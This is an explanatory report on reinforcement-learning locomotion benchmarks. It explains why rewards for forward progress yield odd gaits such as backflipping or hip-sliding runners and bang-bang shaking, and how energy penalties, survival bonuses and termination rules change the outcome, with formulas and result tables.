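# Why rewards for forward progress produce strange gaits, and what energy costs fix

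## How simulated bodies learn to walk, and how gaits are described

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score called the reward. One of the most common exercises is getting a legged body to move. The body can be a real robot, but more often it is a set of rigid parts and joints in a physics simulator. The program must learn which motors to drive and when.

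The simplest reward for learning to walk is a progress reward, which increases with forward speed or distance and has no term for how the body moves. Training on it produces a policy, a learned rule that chooses the body's next action from its sensor readings. Such policies often move the body forward quickly, but with gaits that no animal uses and that fail when the ground or the body changes. A common remedy is to subtract an energy cost, a penalty for using the motors, from the reward. This report covers why progress rewards produce these gaits and how far an energy cost corrects them.

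### The training loop

HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional simulated runner with one front leg and one back leg, is a convenient example of how training works. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page gives its specification; the foundation maintains Gymnasium, a standard collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. Training repeats the following short cycle many times.

1. The simulator outputs the state of the body. For HalfCheetah this is 17 numbers, mostly joint angles and speeds.
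2. The policy, usually a neural network, turns those numbers into an action: six torques (turning forces), one for each driven joint, each between −1 and 1.
3. The simulator applies the torques and advances the physics by 0.05 seconds.
4. A formula fixed in advance by the designer gives the reward for that step.
5. The learning algorithm uses the record of states, actions and rewards to adjust the policy.

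After 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, the episode ends and the body starts again close to its initial pose.

The adjustment in step 5 aims to raise the expected sum of rewards. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, a study of how the set-up of a task affects what a policy learns, define that sum in the usual way:

J(φ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

φ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, rₜ for the reward at step t, and E for the average over the episodes the policy generates. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reda and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead carries about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Their policies acted 60 times a second, so 100 steps last under two seconds. J depends only on rewards, so two policies with the same J are equally good by this measure, however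 different they look.

Algorithms differ in how they raise J. *Learning to Locomote* uses TD3, which trains a second network to predict the rewards that will follow an action, then shifts the policy toward actions with higher predictions. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of PPO, which makes an action more probable if the rewards after it are higher than expected. Both methods improve a policy by gradually changing what it already does, so they can get stuck in a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves even though a very different behaviour would score higher.

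The action need not be a torque. In much of robotics and animation the policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller converts the target into a torque:

τ = −k_p(q − q̄) − k_d q̇

In this formula, q is the joint's current angle, q̄ is the target angle, q̇ is the joint's speed, and k_p and k_d are constants chosen by the designer. The controller behaves like a damped spring that pulls the joint toward its target. Reda and colleagues found that policies with target angles often learned faster at first but could settle on lower rewards than policies with direct torques. The target-angle policies were also more prone to the local optimum of standing still, because constant target angles are enough to keep a body standing.

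### The test bodies and their rewards

Gymnasium's five standard walkers and runners use the MuJoCo physics engine. Hopper has a torso and one leg, and Walker2d has a torso and two legs. These two and HalfCheetah move only in a vertical plane. Ant, which has four legs, and Humanoid, which has arms, legs and a jointed waist, move in three dimensions. According to the Farama Foundation's announcement of the current version, *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, these environments date from 2016 and have been used in hundreds if not thousands of papers. The announcement dates the body models to about 2012 and describes them as unrealistic compared with actual robots.

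The most elaborate reward of the five is Humanoid's. From the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, the default reward for one step is

r = 5 + 1.25v − 0.1‖a‖² − contact cost

The 5 is a survival bonus that the body receives for every step in which it has not fallen. The second term is the progress reward, where v is the forward speed in metres per second. The third term is the control cost, where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the 17 torques. The contact cost penalizes hard collisions and equals 5 × 10⁻⁷ times the squared contact forces, up to a cap.

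So a reward that people describe as being for forward motion already includes an energy cost, and the size of that cost is what matters. Humanoid has 17 motors, and their torques cannot exceed 0.4 in either direction, so the control cost is at most 17 × 0.4² × 0.1, or about 0.27 a step. A humanoid that drove every motor at full strength all the time would offset the whole penalty by moving 0.22 m/s faster. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D* and *Ant* pages list the default settings needed to do the same calculation for those bodies.

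| Body | Driven joints | Survival bonus | Reward per 1 m/s | Control weight | Largest control cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | none | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Humanoid | 17 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Ant | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |

The control cost in Hopper and Walker2d is negligible, since full effort reduces the reward by only as much as a few millimetres per second of speed adds. Ant is the exception, because full effort there cancels the reward for moving at 4 m/s. Rewards outside Gymnasium follow a similar pattern. Heess and colleagues, who wanted a simple reward based on forward progress, gave their four-legged body a reward equal to its forward speed minus 0.01 times the squared torques, plus a small term for staying upright. Experiments "with and without" an energy cost therefore often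 compare a negligible cost with one large enough to change the result.

Designers treat the weight as a setting to tune. The Farama Foundation advises people who load their own robot model to start with a control weight of 0 and increase it as needed. Its examples use 0.001 for ANYmal B, a four-legged robot, and 0.05 for the smaller Go1, both well below Ant's default of 0.5.

Some benchmarks have also had faults that affect gait. The Farama Foundation notes in its version history that in versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had about twice the friction of the right (1.9 against 0.9). A limp in an older Walker2d result may come from this mismatch rather than from the reward. In version 4 of Humanoid, a bug kept the contact cost at zero.

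### Falling, surviving and regularizing

Most of these environments end an episode as soon as the body falls or leaves a permitted posture, a rule known as early termination. Humanoid's episode ends when its torso height leaves the range of 1 to 2 metres. Hopper must keep its torso above 0.7 metres and within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright, whereas Walker2d may lean by up to 1 radian (57 degrees). HalfCheetah has no such rule and can continue in any position. These limits restrict which gaits a body can learn, whatever its reward, so a Hopper cannot learn to travel bent double.

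Early termination works together with the survival bonus, because a fall forfeits all later bonuses. Reda and colleagues tested three sizes of bonus on a version of Walker2d in PyBullet, a different simulator, and averaged ten training runs for each. To keep the comparison fair, they left the bonus out when scoring the finished policies. The default bonus of 1 gave by far the best result. Without any bonus, a basic walk was too hard to discover, and the policies ended up falling forward. With a bonus of 5, the body balanced but never took a step.

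The survival bonus also limits how heavy an energy cost can be. An Ant that strained at full torque without moving would gain 1 for survival and lose 4 for control, a net loss of at least 3 on every step. If it could find no better option, falling over at once would score higher because it would stop the losses.

An energy cost enters the reward in the general form

r = task reward − λ × energy cost

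where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much the cost counts. A modest λ makes the cost a regularizer, meaning an added term that favours some solutions over others that do about equally well on the task. Suppose two gaits both reach 1 m/s, each earning 1 per step, and their squared torques sum to 1 and 3. With λ = 0.001 they differ by 0.002 a step, which random variation in training would easily swamp. With λ = 0.1 the difference is 0.2 a step, or 200 over a full episode, and the cheaper gait has a clear advantage. Above λ = 1 even the cheaper gait costs more than its speed earns. If standing still is free, standing still then wins, and the term has stopped choosing between ways of doing the task and has replaced the task. (The word has other uses. The PPO algorithm contains a regularization term that limits how far one update may change the policy, which has nothing to do with energy.)

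### Walk, trot and gallop

Calling a learned gait strange requires a description of ordinary gaits. A gait is a repeating pattern of leg movements, and a stride is one full repetition. Biologists identify gaits mainly by footfalls, using two measures. *Linking Gait Dynamics to Mechanical Cost of Legged Locomotion* (Lee and Harris, 2018) sets out both. Phase is when a foot lands, as a fraction of the stride. Duty factor is the fraction of the stride that the foot spends on the ground. Walking and running have the same phases in humans, with one foot landing at 0% and the other at 50%, but they differ in duty factor. In human running it falls below 0.5, so there are moments when both feet are in the air.

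Four legs allow more patterns. Vincelette (2023), in *The Characteristics, Distribution, Function, and Origin of Alternative Lateral Horse Gaits*, gives the footfalls and typical speeds for horses:

- **Walk**, at about 1.4 to 1.8 m/s. The feet land one at a time, in the order left hind, left front, right hind, right front, with four even beats. Each hind foot is down for 60 to 70% of the stride.
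- **Trot**, at about 2.5 to 6.5 m/s. Diagonal pairs land together, left hind with right front and then right hind with left front, in two even beats. All four feet may leave the ground between beats.
- **Gallop**, at the upper end of a range from about 9 to 15 m/s. The order is left hind, right hind, left front, right front, or its mirror image, with uneven beats and a phase in which no foot touches the ground. The canter, a three-beat relative, covers the lower part of the range.

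Animals and robots also use other gaits. In a pace, the two legs on one side move together. In a bound, the front feet land together and so do the hind feet, and in a pronk all four feet land at once. Walk, trot and pace are symmetrical gaits because the left and right feet of each pair, front or hind, land half a stride apart, while gallop, bound and pronk are asymmetrical.

Footfalls do not fully describe a gait. Birds can run with a foot always on the ground, and Lee and Harris point out that this "grounded" running has the same phases as walking and, like walking, a duty factor above 0.5, although the body moves differently. Similarly, a simulated quadruped whose feet land in the order of a trot may move quite unlike a trotting dog.

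### Cost of transport and the Froude number

Comparing the economy of two gaits takes a measure that allows for distance and body size. Cost of transport is the energy used per unit of distance, usually also divided by the body's mass or weight:

cost of transport = E / (m g d) = P / (m g v)

The cost of transport is E/(m g d), or equivalently P/(m g v), where E is the energy used over distance d, m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), P is the power and v is the speed. Dividing the energy per unit distance by the weight, m g, gives a number without units. A 12 kg robot that draws 100 watts at 0.9 m/s has a cost of transport of about 0.94.

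The cost of transport depends on which energy is counted in E. A robot uses some electricity for computing and loses some as heat in its motors, and some of an animal's metabolic energy doesn't become mechanical work either. Lee and Harris therefore recommend comparing robots with animals by the mechanical cost of transport, which counts only the mechanical work of moving the body. They wrote in 2018 that some robots had matched or beaten animals on total cost, typically by moving extremely slowly or recovering energy, but none had matched animals' low mechanical cost at the speeds animals use.

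Speed needs a similar correction, because 2 m/s is a stroll for a horse and a sprint for a small robot. The Froude number supplies it:

Fr = v² / (g h)

where h is hip height, or leg length in some studies. A body with hips 0.27 m high moving at 0.9 m/s has a Froude number of 0.81 / (9.81 × 0.27), or about 0.31. A horse with hips 1.11 m high reaches the same value at about 1.8 m/s, the top of its walking range. The principle of dynamic similarity, which *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity* credits to the zoologist R. McNeill Alexander, holds that similar bodies use the same gait at equal Froude numbers.

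The Froude number is linked to gait because a walking body swings in an arc over its planted foot, and gravity has to supply the pull that keeps it on the arc. Above a Froude number of 1, about 10 km/h for an average person, gravity is too weak to do this and the body leaves the ground. Animals change gait well before that. *Muscle-Driven Predictive Physics Simulations of Quadrupedal Locomotion in the Horse* places the switch from walking to running gaits, in horses and other mammals, at Froude numbers of 0.4 to 0.6. That is 2.1 to 2.6 m/s for the 1.11 m horse and 1.0 to 1.3 m/s for the body with 0.27 m hips, so one would expect the smaller body to walk at 0.9 m/s.

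The Froude number rule is approximate, and it is least accurate near maximum speed. If the rule held there, maximum running speed would change in only one direction as animals get larger, but it does not. *Dynamic similarity and the peculiar allometry of maximum running speed* treats this mismatch as a problem for the Froude number, since preferred speeds and gait changes tend to occur at fixed proportions of an animal's maximum sustained speed.

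## What agents rewarded for forward progress do

The reported strange gaits are of five kinds: odd postures, lopsided or backward gaits, wasted motion, rapid shaking, and movement that relies on simulator errors. Most reports describe only one run or a few, and several of the rewards included terms other than forward progress.

### Odd postures

The best-known case is a HalfCheetah that travels on its back. In an essay on the practical difficulties of reinforcement learning, Irpan (2018) describes one training run that ended this way and gives the reward only as the runner's velocity.

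Irpan also offers a guess at how this happened. Falling forward scored higher than standing still, so the policy learned to fall forward every time. It then found a single burst of force that turned the fall into a backflip, which scored slightly more. Once the policy consistently did the backflip, HalfCheetah always ended up on its back, and pushing itself along from there was probably easier to learn than getting up and running. Irpan thinks the reward was good enough, but training got stuck in a poor local optimum before it found the better gait. He reserves the term "reward hacking" for clever solutions that score higher than the one the designer had in mind, which he thinks are much rarer.

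HalfCheetah can get stuck like this because, unlike most of the other bodies, it has no early termination. Ending an episode early, as Humanoid's height limit does, saves computing time and keeps the thrashing after a fall from obscuring the value of the good steps before it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, recounts what happened when Batra and colleagues removed the height limit in their 2024 work on a simulated humanoid.

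Batra's team used an algorithm that searches for many different gaits at once and sorts them by the share of time each foot spends on the ground. They had assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground nearly all the time. Without the height limit, the humanoid immediately fell over and propelled itself with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and almost never touching the ground with its feet. Dharna and colleagues compare this with an earlier result from a related search method, MAP-Elites, in which a six-legged robot could move quickly by flipping upside down, again with its feet off the ground.

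Both searches were looking for variety, so we can't infer from them how often a plain progress reward would produce the same gaits. They do show that these bodies can move fast without using their feet, and that a termination rule had kept one such gait from appearing on the humanoid.

### Lopsided and backward gaits

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained Gymnasium's standard bodies with a very simple method. It nudges the policy's parameters in random directions, runs each version, and moves the parameters toward the versions that scored better. The policies were linear, meaning that each torque was a weighted sum of the sensor readings, with no neural network. The Humanoid still learned many distinct gaits, including hopping on one leg, walking backwards and swirling. So odd gaits do not depend on large networks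 or elaborate algorithms.

Walking backwards can earn a progress reward because the reward measures the body's speed along the track, not which way the body faces. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, also found a backward gait, using a different method. They simulated DARwIn-OP, a small commercial humanoid, and measured reward in metres travelled per action. Their program tried short sequences of joint positions and kept those that moved the robot without toppling it. Three trials of 24 hours each produced more than 15 gaits that could carry the robot 5 metres to the edge of its arena. Only some resembled human walking, and the best went backwards. It reached only 0.084 m/s, though, while the best known speed for that robot was 0.341 m/s, so a longer search might well have found a faster forward gait.

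A more recent example of asymmetry is TARS3D, a 25 cm robot modelled on the block-shaped robot in the film *Interstellar*. It has four legs side by side, each of which can lengthen and shorten. In *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, Sripada and Warrier (2025) trained a policy for it in simulation. When the target direction differed from the robot's starting direction, the policy kept one side of the body mostly upright while the other side swung back and forth.

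### Wasted motion and shaking

TARS3D also showed two kinds of apparently wasted motion. When the reward for heading toward the target dominated, the robot learned a frog-like hop, twisting toward the goal as it went. Sripada and Warrier also wanted it to roll like a wheel, so they added a reward for spinning. When that reward dominated, the robot rocked in place, because rocking earned the spin reward without any travel. The robot rolled properly only after they locked its outer hip joints at 90 degrees.

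The reward in these experiments already penalized energy use, large actions and joint-limit violations, so an energy cost does not guarantee an ordinary gait. Sripada and Warrier give no weights for the penalties, which may have been too small to matter. They also count the frog hop as a discovery. They measured the cost of transport for rolling but not for hopping, so the judgement that the hop wastes energy rests on its appearance, which is a poor guide for a robot with no animal counterpart.

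Rapid shaking is less well documented. The clearest locomotion example is the tapping gait that Fu and colleagues saw, discussed later with their experiments on energy costs. Irpan describes a related failure in Reacher, a simulated two-segment arm that should move its tip to a target. In one run, the initial policy output extreme values, so the arm spun at full force. Stopping it would have taken several corrective actions in a row, and the policy never learned to do this. The small control cost in Reacher's reward was not enough to prevent the spinning.

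### Errors in the simulator

A simulator only approximates physics, and a policy may come to depend on the simulator's errors. None of the gaits above is known to depend on such errors. Dharna and colleagues list the hip-sliding humanoid among exploits of physics-engine bugs, but they don't identify a bug. Sliding on the hips is physically possible, even though the designers expected the humanoid to walk on its feet.

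The well-documented exploits come from a hide-and-seek game that Baker and colleagues built in MuJoCo in 2020. Agents were rewarded for hiding or finding, not for forward progress. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it over to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the agents moved by applying a force directly to themselves, even when they were off the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall, so the seekers could not use it.

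Gymnasium's legged bodies cannot box surf, because they move by applying torques at their joints and need something to push against. Errors in contact physics, like the one behind the vanishing ramp, are a greater concern, since every gait depends on how the simulator handles contact between the feet and the ground.

### How common the odd gaits are

Heess and colleagues found that their humanoid's behaviour varied greatly between training runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Some differences came with slower learning or a lower final reward, which suggests local optima. Others did not, which suggests that different gaits could earn about the same reward. Heess and colleagues called some of the results "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory", though they also obtained several good-looking and successful policies for each type of terrain.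 Their two-legged planar walker and their quadruped varied far less, which they attributed largely to the humanoid's many joints. The humanoid has 21 driven joints, while the walker has 6 and the quadruped has 8.

Mania and colleagues tested the most seeds, 100 for each body. Training succeeded on about 70% of seeds for every body except Walker2d, which succeeded on only 20%. Some of the failed runs were slow and would have reached high rewards with more training, while others had settled into a local optimum. The one-legged, backward and swirling gaits came from seeds on which the Humanoid learned slowly. Mania and colleagues do not say how many seeds produced each gait, so the 30% failure rate does not show how often strange gaits occur.

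The table lists what each reward contained and how many runs lie behind each result.

| Body | Reward | Result | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (Irpan) | Velocity | Moves on its back | One |
| Humanoid (Heess and colleagues) | Speed up to a cap, a small bonus for not falling, penalties for torque and for leaving the centre line | Varied, some gaits odd | Several seeds, no count by gait |
| Humanoid (Mania and colleagues) | Gymnasium default without the survival bonus | One-legged, backward and swirling gaits, among others | 100 seeds, no count by gait |
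| Humanoid (Batra, retold by Dharna and colleagues) | Search for variety in foot contact, no height limit | Slides on its hips | No count |
| Six-legged robot (MAP-Elites, also in Dharna and colleagues) | Search for varied, fast gaits | Moves upside down | No count |
| DARwIn-OP (Rong and colleagues) | Distance per action | Best gait goes backwards | Three trials |
| TARS3D (Sripada and Warrier) | Progress, upright bonus, penalties for energy, large actions and joint limits | Frog-like hop, one-sided gait | No count |

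Judging a gait requires watching it as well as checking its score. A Humanoid that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 steps collects about 5,000 from the survival bonus alone. Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training because their method tended to find this behaviour when it was in place. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, had used 5,280 as the score at which a Humanoid counts as trained. At the current default forward reward of 1.25 per m/s, the extra 280 amounts to an average speed of about 0.2 m/s, ignoring the small control cost. Rajeswaran and colleagues checked by eye that policies with such scores could do the task, but a reader who sees only the number cannot tell a slow walk from a long stand followed by a fall forward.

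### What recent robot projects report

The HalfCheetah and Humanoid results are now mostly of historical interest. People who train real robots today rarely reward progress alone. They start from a list of reward terms that describe how the robot should move, and they treat the old problems mainly as reasons to add another term.

*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a project on four-legged robots, uses a reward that includes a gait term for the timing of foot contacts. It also gives large weights to foot clearance and time in the air so that the policy lifts the feet properly. In earlier attempts, the policy drove joints to their limits for a single time step, and the robot's lower legs scraped the ground when it moved backwards. The project added a heavy penalty for hitting the joint limits and a contact penalty for the scraping. It also penalized the force on the feet to soften the landings and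 protect the hardware.

*Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with a reward for matching a commanded velocity. To make the gait more natural, it adds terms that keep the joints near their default positions and two terms that encourage longer, less frequent steps. The last two would be unnecessary if the policy already took long, slow steps, so they are indirect evidence that short, quick steps are still a common outcome.

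Neither project trained matched policies with and without the gait terms, so we can't tell from them how much each term contributes. The reported faults are also milder than a robot running on its back. Modern training starts from a sensible standing pose and usually ends the episode when the robot's body hits the ground, which excludes the most extreme gaits.

### Brittleness

Learned gaits can also fail when conditions change slightly. In the standard PyBullet tasks, the body starts each episode in nearly the same position. Reda and colleagues tested the effect of widening the range of starting joint angles by a factor κ. At κ = 0 the range is the usual narrow one, and at κ = 1 each joint can start anywhere in its range. They then compared policies trained on narrow starts with policies trained on the same wide starts used in the test.

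| Body | κ in the test | Trained on the same starts | Trained on narrow starts | Narrow as a share of matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,358.83 | 644.02 | 27% |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 1,792.50 | 199.11 | 11% |
| Walker2D | 1 | 584.91 | 9.78 | 2% |
| Hopper | 0.3 | 1,357.53 | 761.47 | 56% |
| Ant | 1 | 3,139.38 | 1,647.18 | 52% |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,001.52 | 2,117.88 | 106% |

From the widest starts, the standard Walker2D policy scored 9.78, against 584.91 for a policy trained on them. Those starts are hard for any policy, though, and even 584.91 is less than a quarter of the 2,459.30 that the standard policy earns from its usual start. The results for κ = 0.3 are more informative because those starts are manageable. A policy trained on them scored only 4% below the standard policy's usual result, while the standard policy lost almost three quarters of its score.

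HalfCheetah held up best. Its narrowly trained policy lost about a quarter of its usual score of 2,808.28 but did slightly better than the policy trained on the wide starts. Reda and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah and Ant are so stable on the ground that they quickly settle into similar positions however they start. This explanation fits HalfCheetah better than Ant, whose score fell by nearly half compared with the matched policy.

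Rajeswaran and colleagues had reported the same weakness three years earlier. Their policies for the standard tasks walked well from an upright start, but a small push made the walker fall, and it could not get up. A simulated swimmer could not turn back once something changed its heading. The team then removed early termination from the tasks and started some episodes with the walker lying on the ground, so that it had to learn to stand up as well as walk. To test the policies, they pushed the walker and the hopper for half a second along the direction of travel and measured how far each one travelled. None of the policies had been pushed in training, and those trained from varied starts did best.

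The redesigned tasks also differed from the originals in other ways. The control weight for the hopper and walker was 0.1, a hundred times Gymnasium's default, and a new term rewarded keeping the torso at a set height. Rajeswaran and colleagues also made some bodies heavier or weaker, and noticed that these moved more realistically. So the improvement over the standard benchmark has several possible causes. Their comparison of narrow and varied starts, with early termination removed in both cases, is better evidence for the effect of the starts.

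Policies in newer tests withstand much more but are still brittle. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pushed a simulated legged robot walking at 0.3 m/s with forces of 50 to 300 newtons for a tenth of a second. All the policies coped better with pushes along the walking direction than from the side. A push of 190 newtons from the front left knocked over the baseline policies, while a policy that could also adjust the stiffness of the legs recovered. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) trained humanoids in one simulator and tested them in another, with soft ground, altered feet and terrain absent from training. Its method of disturbing the joint torques during training kept the humanoid walking on every seed. Adding disturbances to training does not always make a policy sturdier, since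 a rival method that also did so performed worse than ordinary randomization of the physics, even within the range of conditions it had trained on.

### The training or the gait

A policy can be brittle because training covered too few situations, or because the gait leaves little margin for error. The first explanation has much better support. Reda and colleagues changed only the starting poses. Heess and colleagues kept the reward the same and trained planar walkers and quadrupeds on either flat ground or hurdles. They then tested representative policies on rubble and slopes, and with changed friction and motor strength. Policies trained on hurdles tended to be more robust, clearly so in some tests.

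Training on varied tasks can have the same effect as training on varied terrain. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) compared two-legged robots that had learned only to stand with one that had also learned to walk. When pushed forward while standing, the robot that had learned to walk took a step and recovered its balance, although its training had included no pushes. It was more robust than the standing-only robots, including one that had trained with pushes.

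There is less evidence about the gait itself, but TARS3D offers one suggestive case. A rolling policy trained on flat ground stayed stable on terrain that varied by 1 cm either way, succeeded about a quarter of the time at 1.25 to 1.5 cm, and failed beyond that. Walking worked better on rough ground, and policies trained there always ended up walking. A wheel-like gait probably needs smoother ground, but the rolling policy had trained only on flat ground, so the comparison changes both the training and the gait. Rolling also never appeared unless the joints were locked, even on flat ground, so its absence on rough ground proves little.

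*DeepMimic* (2018) comes closer to separating the two. It trained a simulated humanoid to copy reference motions, using the same method for each motion and without pushing the character during training. The test then applied a force to the pelvis for 0.2 seconds, increasing the force in steps of 10 newtons until the character fell.

| Motion | Largest forward push (N) | Largest sideways push (N) |
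|---|---|---|
| Run | 720 | 300 |
| Spin kick | 690 | 600 |
| Backflip | 440 | 100 |
| Walk | 240 | 300 |
| Cartwheel | 200 | 470 |

The motion clearly matters, since the run withstood three times the forward push that the walk did. But these results don't fully separate the effect of the motion from that of training, because each motion takes the body through different positions during training, and *DeepMimic* attributes much of the robustness to the random variation in actions that training involves. The results also give little support to the idea that natural gaits are sturdy, since the ordinary walk tolerated a smaller forward push than the backflip. A direct test would train a natural and an unnatural gait at the same speed and under the same conditions, then push both, but none of these experiments did that.

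## Why a progress reward leaves the gait undetermined

Odd gaits appear on many bodies and with many learning algorithms, so no single faulty body model or algorithm can explain them. Four features of the usual set-up contribute: most bodies have more joints than the task requires, the reward subtracts little or nothing for effort, training improves whichever gait it finds early, and simulated bodies lack the weaknesses of real ones.

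### Many ways to reach the same speed

Researchers who study human movement call the surplus of joints and muscles the degrees-of-freedom problem. A degree of freedom is one independent way a body can move, such as bending a knee. The neurophysiologist Nikolai Bernstein asked how the nervous system coordinates so many of them when a typical task constrains only a few. *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal* notes that infinitely many arm postures can put the fingertip at the same point, and infinitely many combinations of muscle forces can produce the same turning force at a joint. Morasso (2022) adds in *A Vexing Question in Motor Control* that the path and speed of a movement can also vary without affecting its goal. He considers this abundance useful for learning, because the nervous system can explore many feasible actions before settling on a good one.

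Bernstein's best-known example is a blacksmith whose hammer followed a more consistent path from blow to blow than his body did. *A process account of the uncontrolled manifold structure of joint space variance* describes problems with the original report, but the example shows what to expect of a learned gait, because training corrects only what lowers the reward.

A small example makes this precise. Suppose a body has two motors. Each can exert any force from −3 to 3, and the speed is the sum of the two forces:

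v = u₁ + u₂

The reward is highest when v equals a target speed of 1. Forces of (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) both reach this speed and earn the same reward, although in the second pair one motor pushes at full strength while the other pushes against it. The squared effort, u₁² + u₂², is 0.5 for the first pair and 13 for the second.

Every solution with u₂ = 1 − u₁ is equally good, as long as u₁ lies between −2 and 3. In only a fifth of that range do both motors push forward. In the rest, one motor works against the other. A solution picked at random from the range would have an average squared effort of about 4.7, more than nine times the minimum. The wasteful solutions are not errors from the point of view of the reward, and they greatly outnumber the economical ones. (A penalty on squared effort would favour the even split.)

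A real gait has far more freedom than this. A policy controlling Gymnasium's Humanoid sets 17 torques at every timestep, but the progress term in its reward depends only on forward speed.

Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, show the same kind of tie in actual gaits. They trained a two-legged planar walker with a reward that depended only on the speed of its torso:

r = (5 × clip(v / v_target, 0, 1) + 1) / 6

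The clip function keeps the ratio between 0 and 1, so exceeding the target speed adds no reward. Ordinary training produced a walker that scooted along with the top of its torso dragging on the ground. The team then kept the same reward but replaced 25% of the training data with recordings from a model predictive controller. This kind of controller uses a physics model to plan a fraction of a second ahead, carries out the first action, then plans again. With each of two algorithms, all five training runs then ended in upright walking, with a similar total reward.

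The Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, gave a similar result in simulation. With a simple reward for matching a commanded velocity, it learned to vibrate its legs. With the trotting recordings added, it learned to trot, again for a similar total reward. When Xing and colleagues replaced them with bounding recordings, it learned to bound. On some runs the trot later drifted into something else while the reward stayed high, as one would expect if nothing in the reward kept the gait fixed.

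Rougher ground can break such ties without any change to the reward. Heess and colleagues argued that a wider range of challenges increases the difference in performance between solutions. Two gaits may be equally fast on a flat floor, but only the one that lifts its feet will clear a hurdle. This works only for faults that the terrain exposes, so a gait can clear every hurdle and still waste a great deal of effort.

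### Why free effort leads to full force

If the reward in the two-motor example is speed, with no target, the tie disappears. The best solution is (3, 3), with both motors at their limits, a speed of 6 and a squared effort of 18. A leg cannot push in one direction forever, so the corresponding behaviour on a walking body is bang-bang control, which means driving each motor at full strength one way and then the other.

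Optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing actions over time, explains why free effort favours it. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, apply a standard result to a system with one motor, whose state s changes at the rate

ṡ = f(s) + g(s)a, with −1 ≤ a ≤ 1

Here f(s) is how the state would change with the motor off, a is the motor command, and g(s) is the effect of the motor on the state. The goal is to maximize the total over time of r(s) − c(a), where r is the reward for the state and c is the cost of the action. By Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best action at each moment is the one that maximizes

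r(s) − c(a) + p · (f(s) + g(s)a)

The vector p gives the change in future reward from a small change in each part of the state. Only the terms that contain a affect the choice of action, so the best action maximizes σa − c(a), where σ = p · g(s) is the future reward gained per unit of motor force.

If effort is not penalized, only σa is left. This term is linear in a, so its maximum is at one end of the range. However small σ is, more force increases the term until the motor reaches its limit. Penalizing effort changes the best choice of a, and the result depends on the form of the penalty.

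| Cost of action c(a) | Best action | If σ = 0.4 | If σ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full force in the direction of σ | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute value, \|a\| | Zero if σ is between −1 and 1, otherwise full force | 0 | 1 |
| Square, a² | σ/2, up to the limit | 0.2 | 0.7 |

So an absolute cost produces a motor that is either off or at full force, while a squared cost produces graded force.

The argument assumes continuous time. The benchmark controllers act only 40 to 100 times a second, but Seyde and colleagues found these intervals short enough for the approximation to hold. The argument also leaves the action undetermined when σ is exactly zero, which can happen if the reward stops increasing at a target speed, as it did for the scooting walker. Full force is then only one of many equally good actions.

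Seyde and colleagues tested how well the theory describes learned policies on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a benchmark collection similar to Gymnasium. The tasks included making a simulated cheetah, dog, humanoid, quadruped and two-legged walker run or walk. The team used four quite different algorithms to train both ordinary policies, which can choose any torque within the limits, and policies that could choose only the two extremes for each motor. The extreme-only policies generally did as well as the ordinary ones. The main exceptions were tasks with a penalty on action, where a policy that cannot choose a small force keeps incurring the penalty, and a few pairings of task and algorithm that had other difficulties.

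The ordinary policies also moved toward the extremes. Over 1,000 steps of a trained policy, most actions on the walker and quadruped tasks were near one limit or the other. Seyde and colleagues then trained extreme-only policies to copy ordinary ones, rounding each action of the ordinary policy to full force in one direction or the other. The copies performed well on every task except the humanoid, so for the other bodies the direction of each torque mattered much more than its size.

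Bang-bang control could also account for some of the shaking in learned gaits. *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion* (2018) describes jerky, high-frequency movement as the usual result of training on the standard benchmarks. A motor that uses only torques of −1 and 1 can supply an average of 0.5 by pushing forward three quarters of the time and backward the rest. If it switches fast enough, the limb is too heavy to follow each push and moves almost as it would under a steady torque of 0.5. The speed and the reward hardly change, but the average squared torque is 1 instead of 0.25.

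In simulation, Seyde and colleagues found that extreme-only policies were about as robust as ordinary ones. They varied the mass, shape and friction of the bodies during training, and separately tested trained policies with sensor noise, delays and dropped or frozen readings. They suggest that the body's inertia smooths out the switching. On a real robot, rapid switching wears out the hardware and uses energy, but the simulated tests did not account for either effect.

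### Improving the first gait found

Training starts from nearly random movements and improves them by small changes, so the starting point influences the result.

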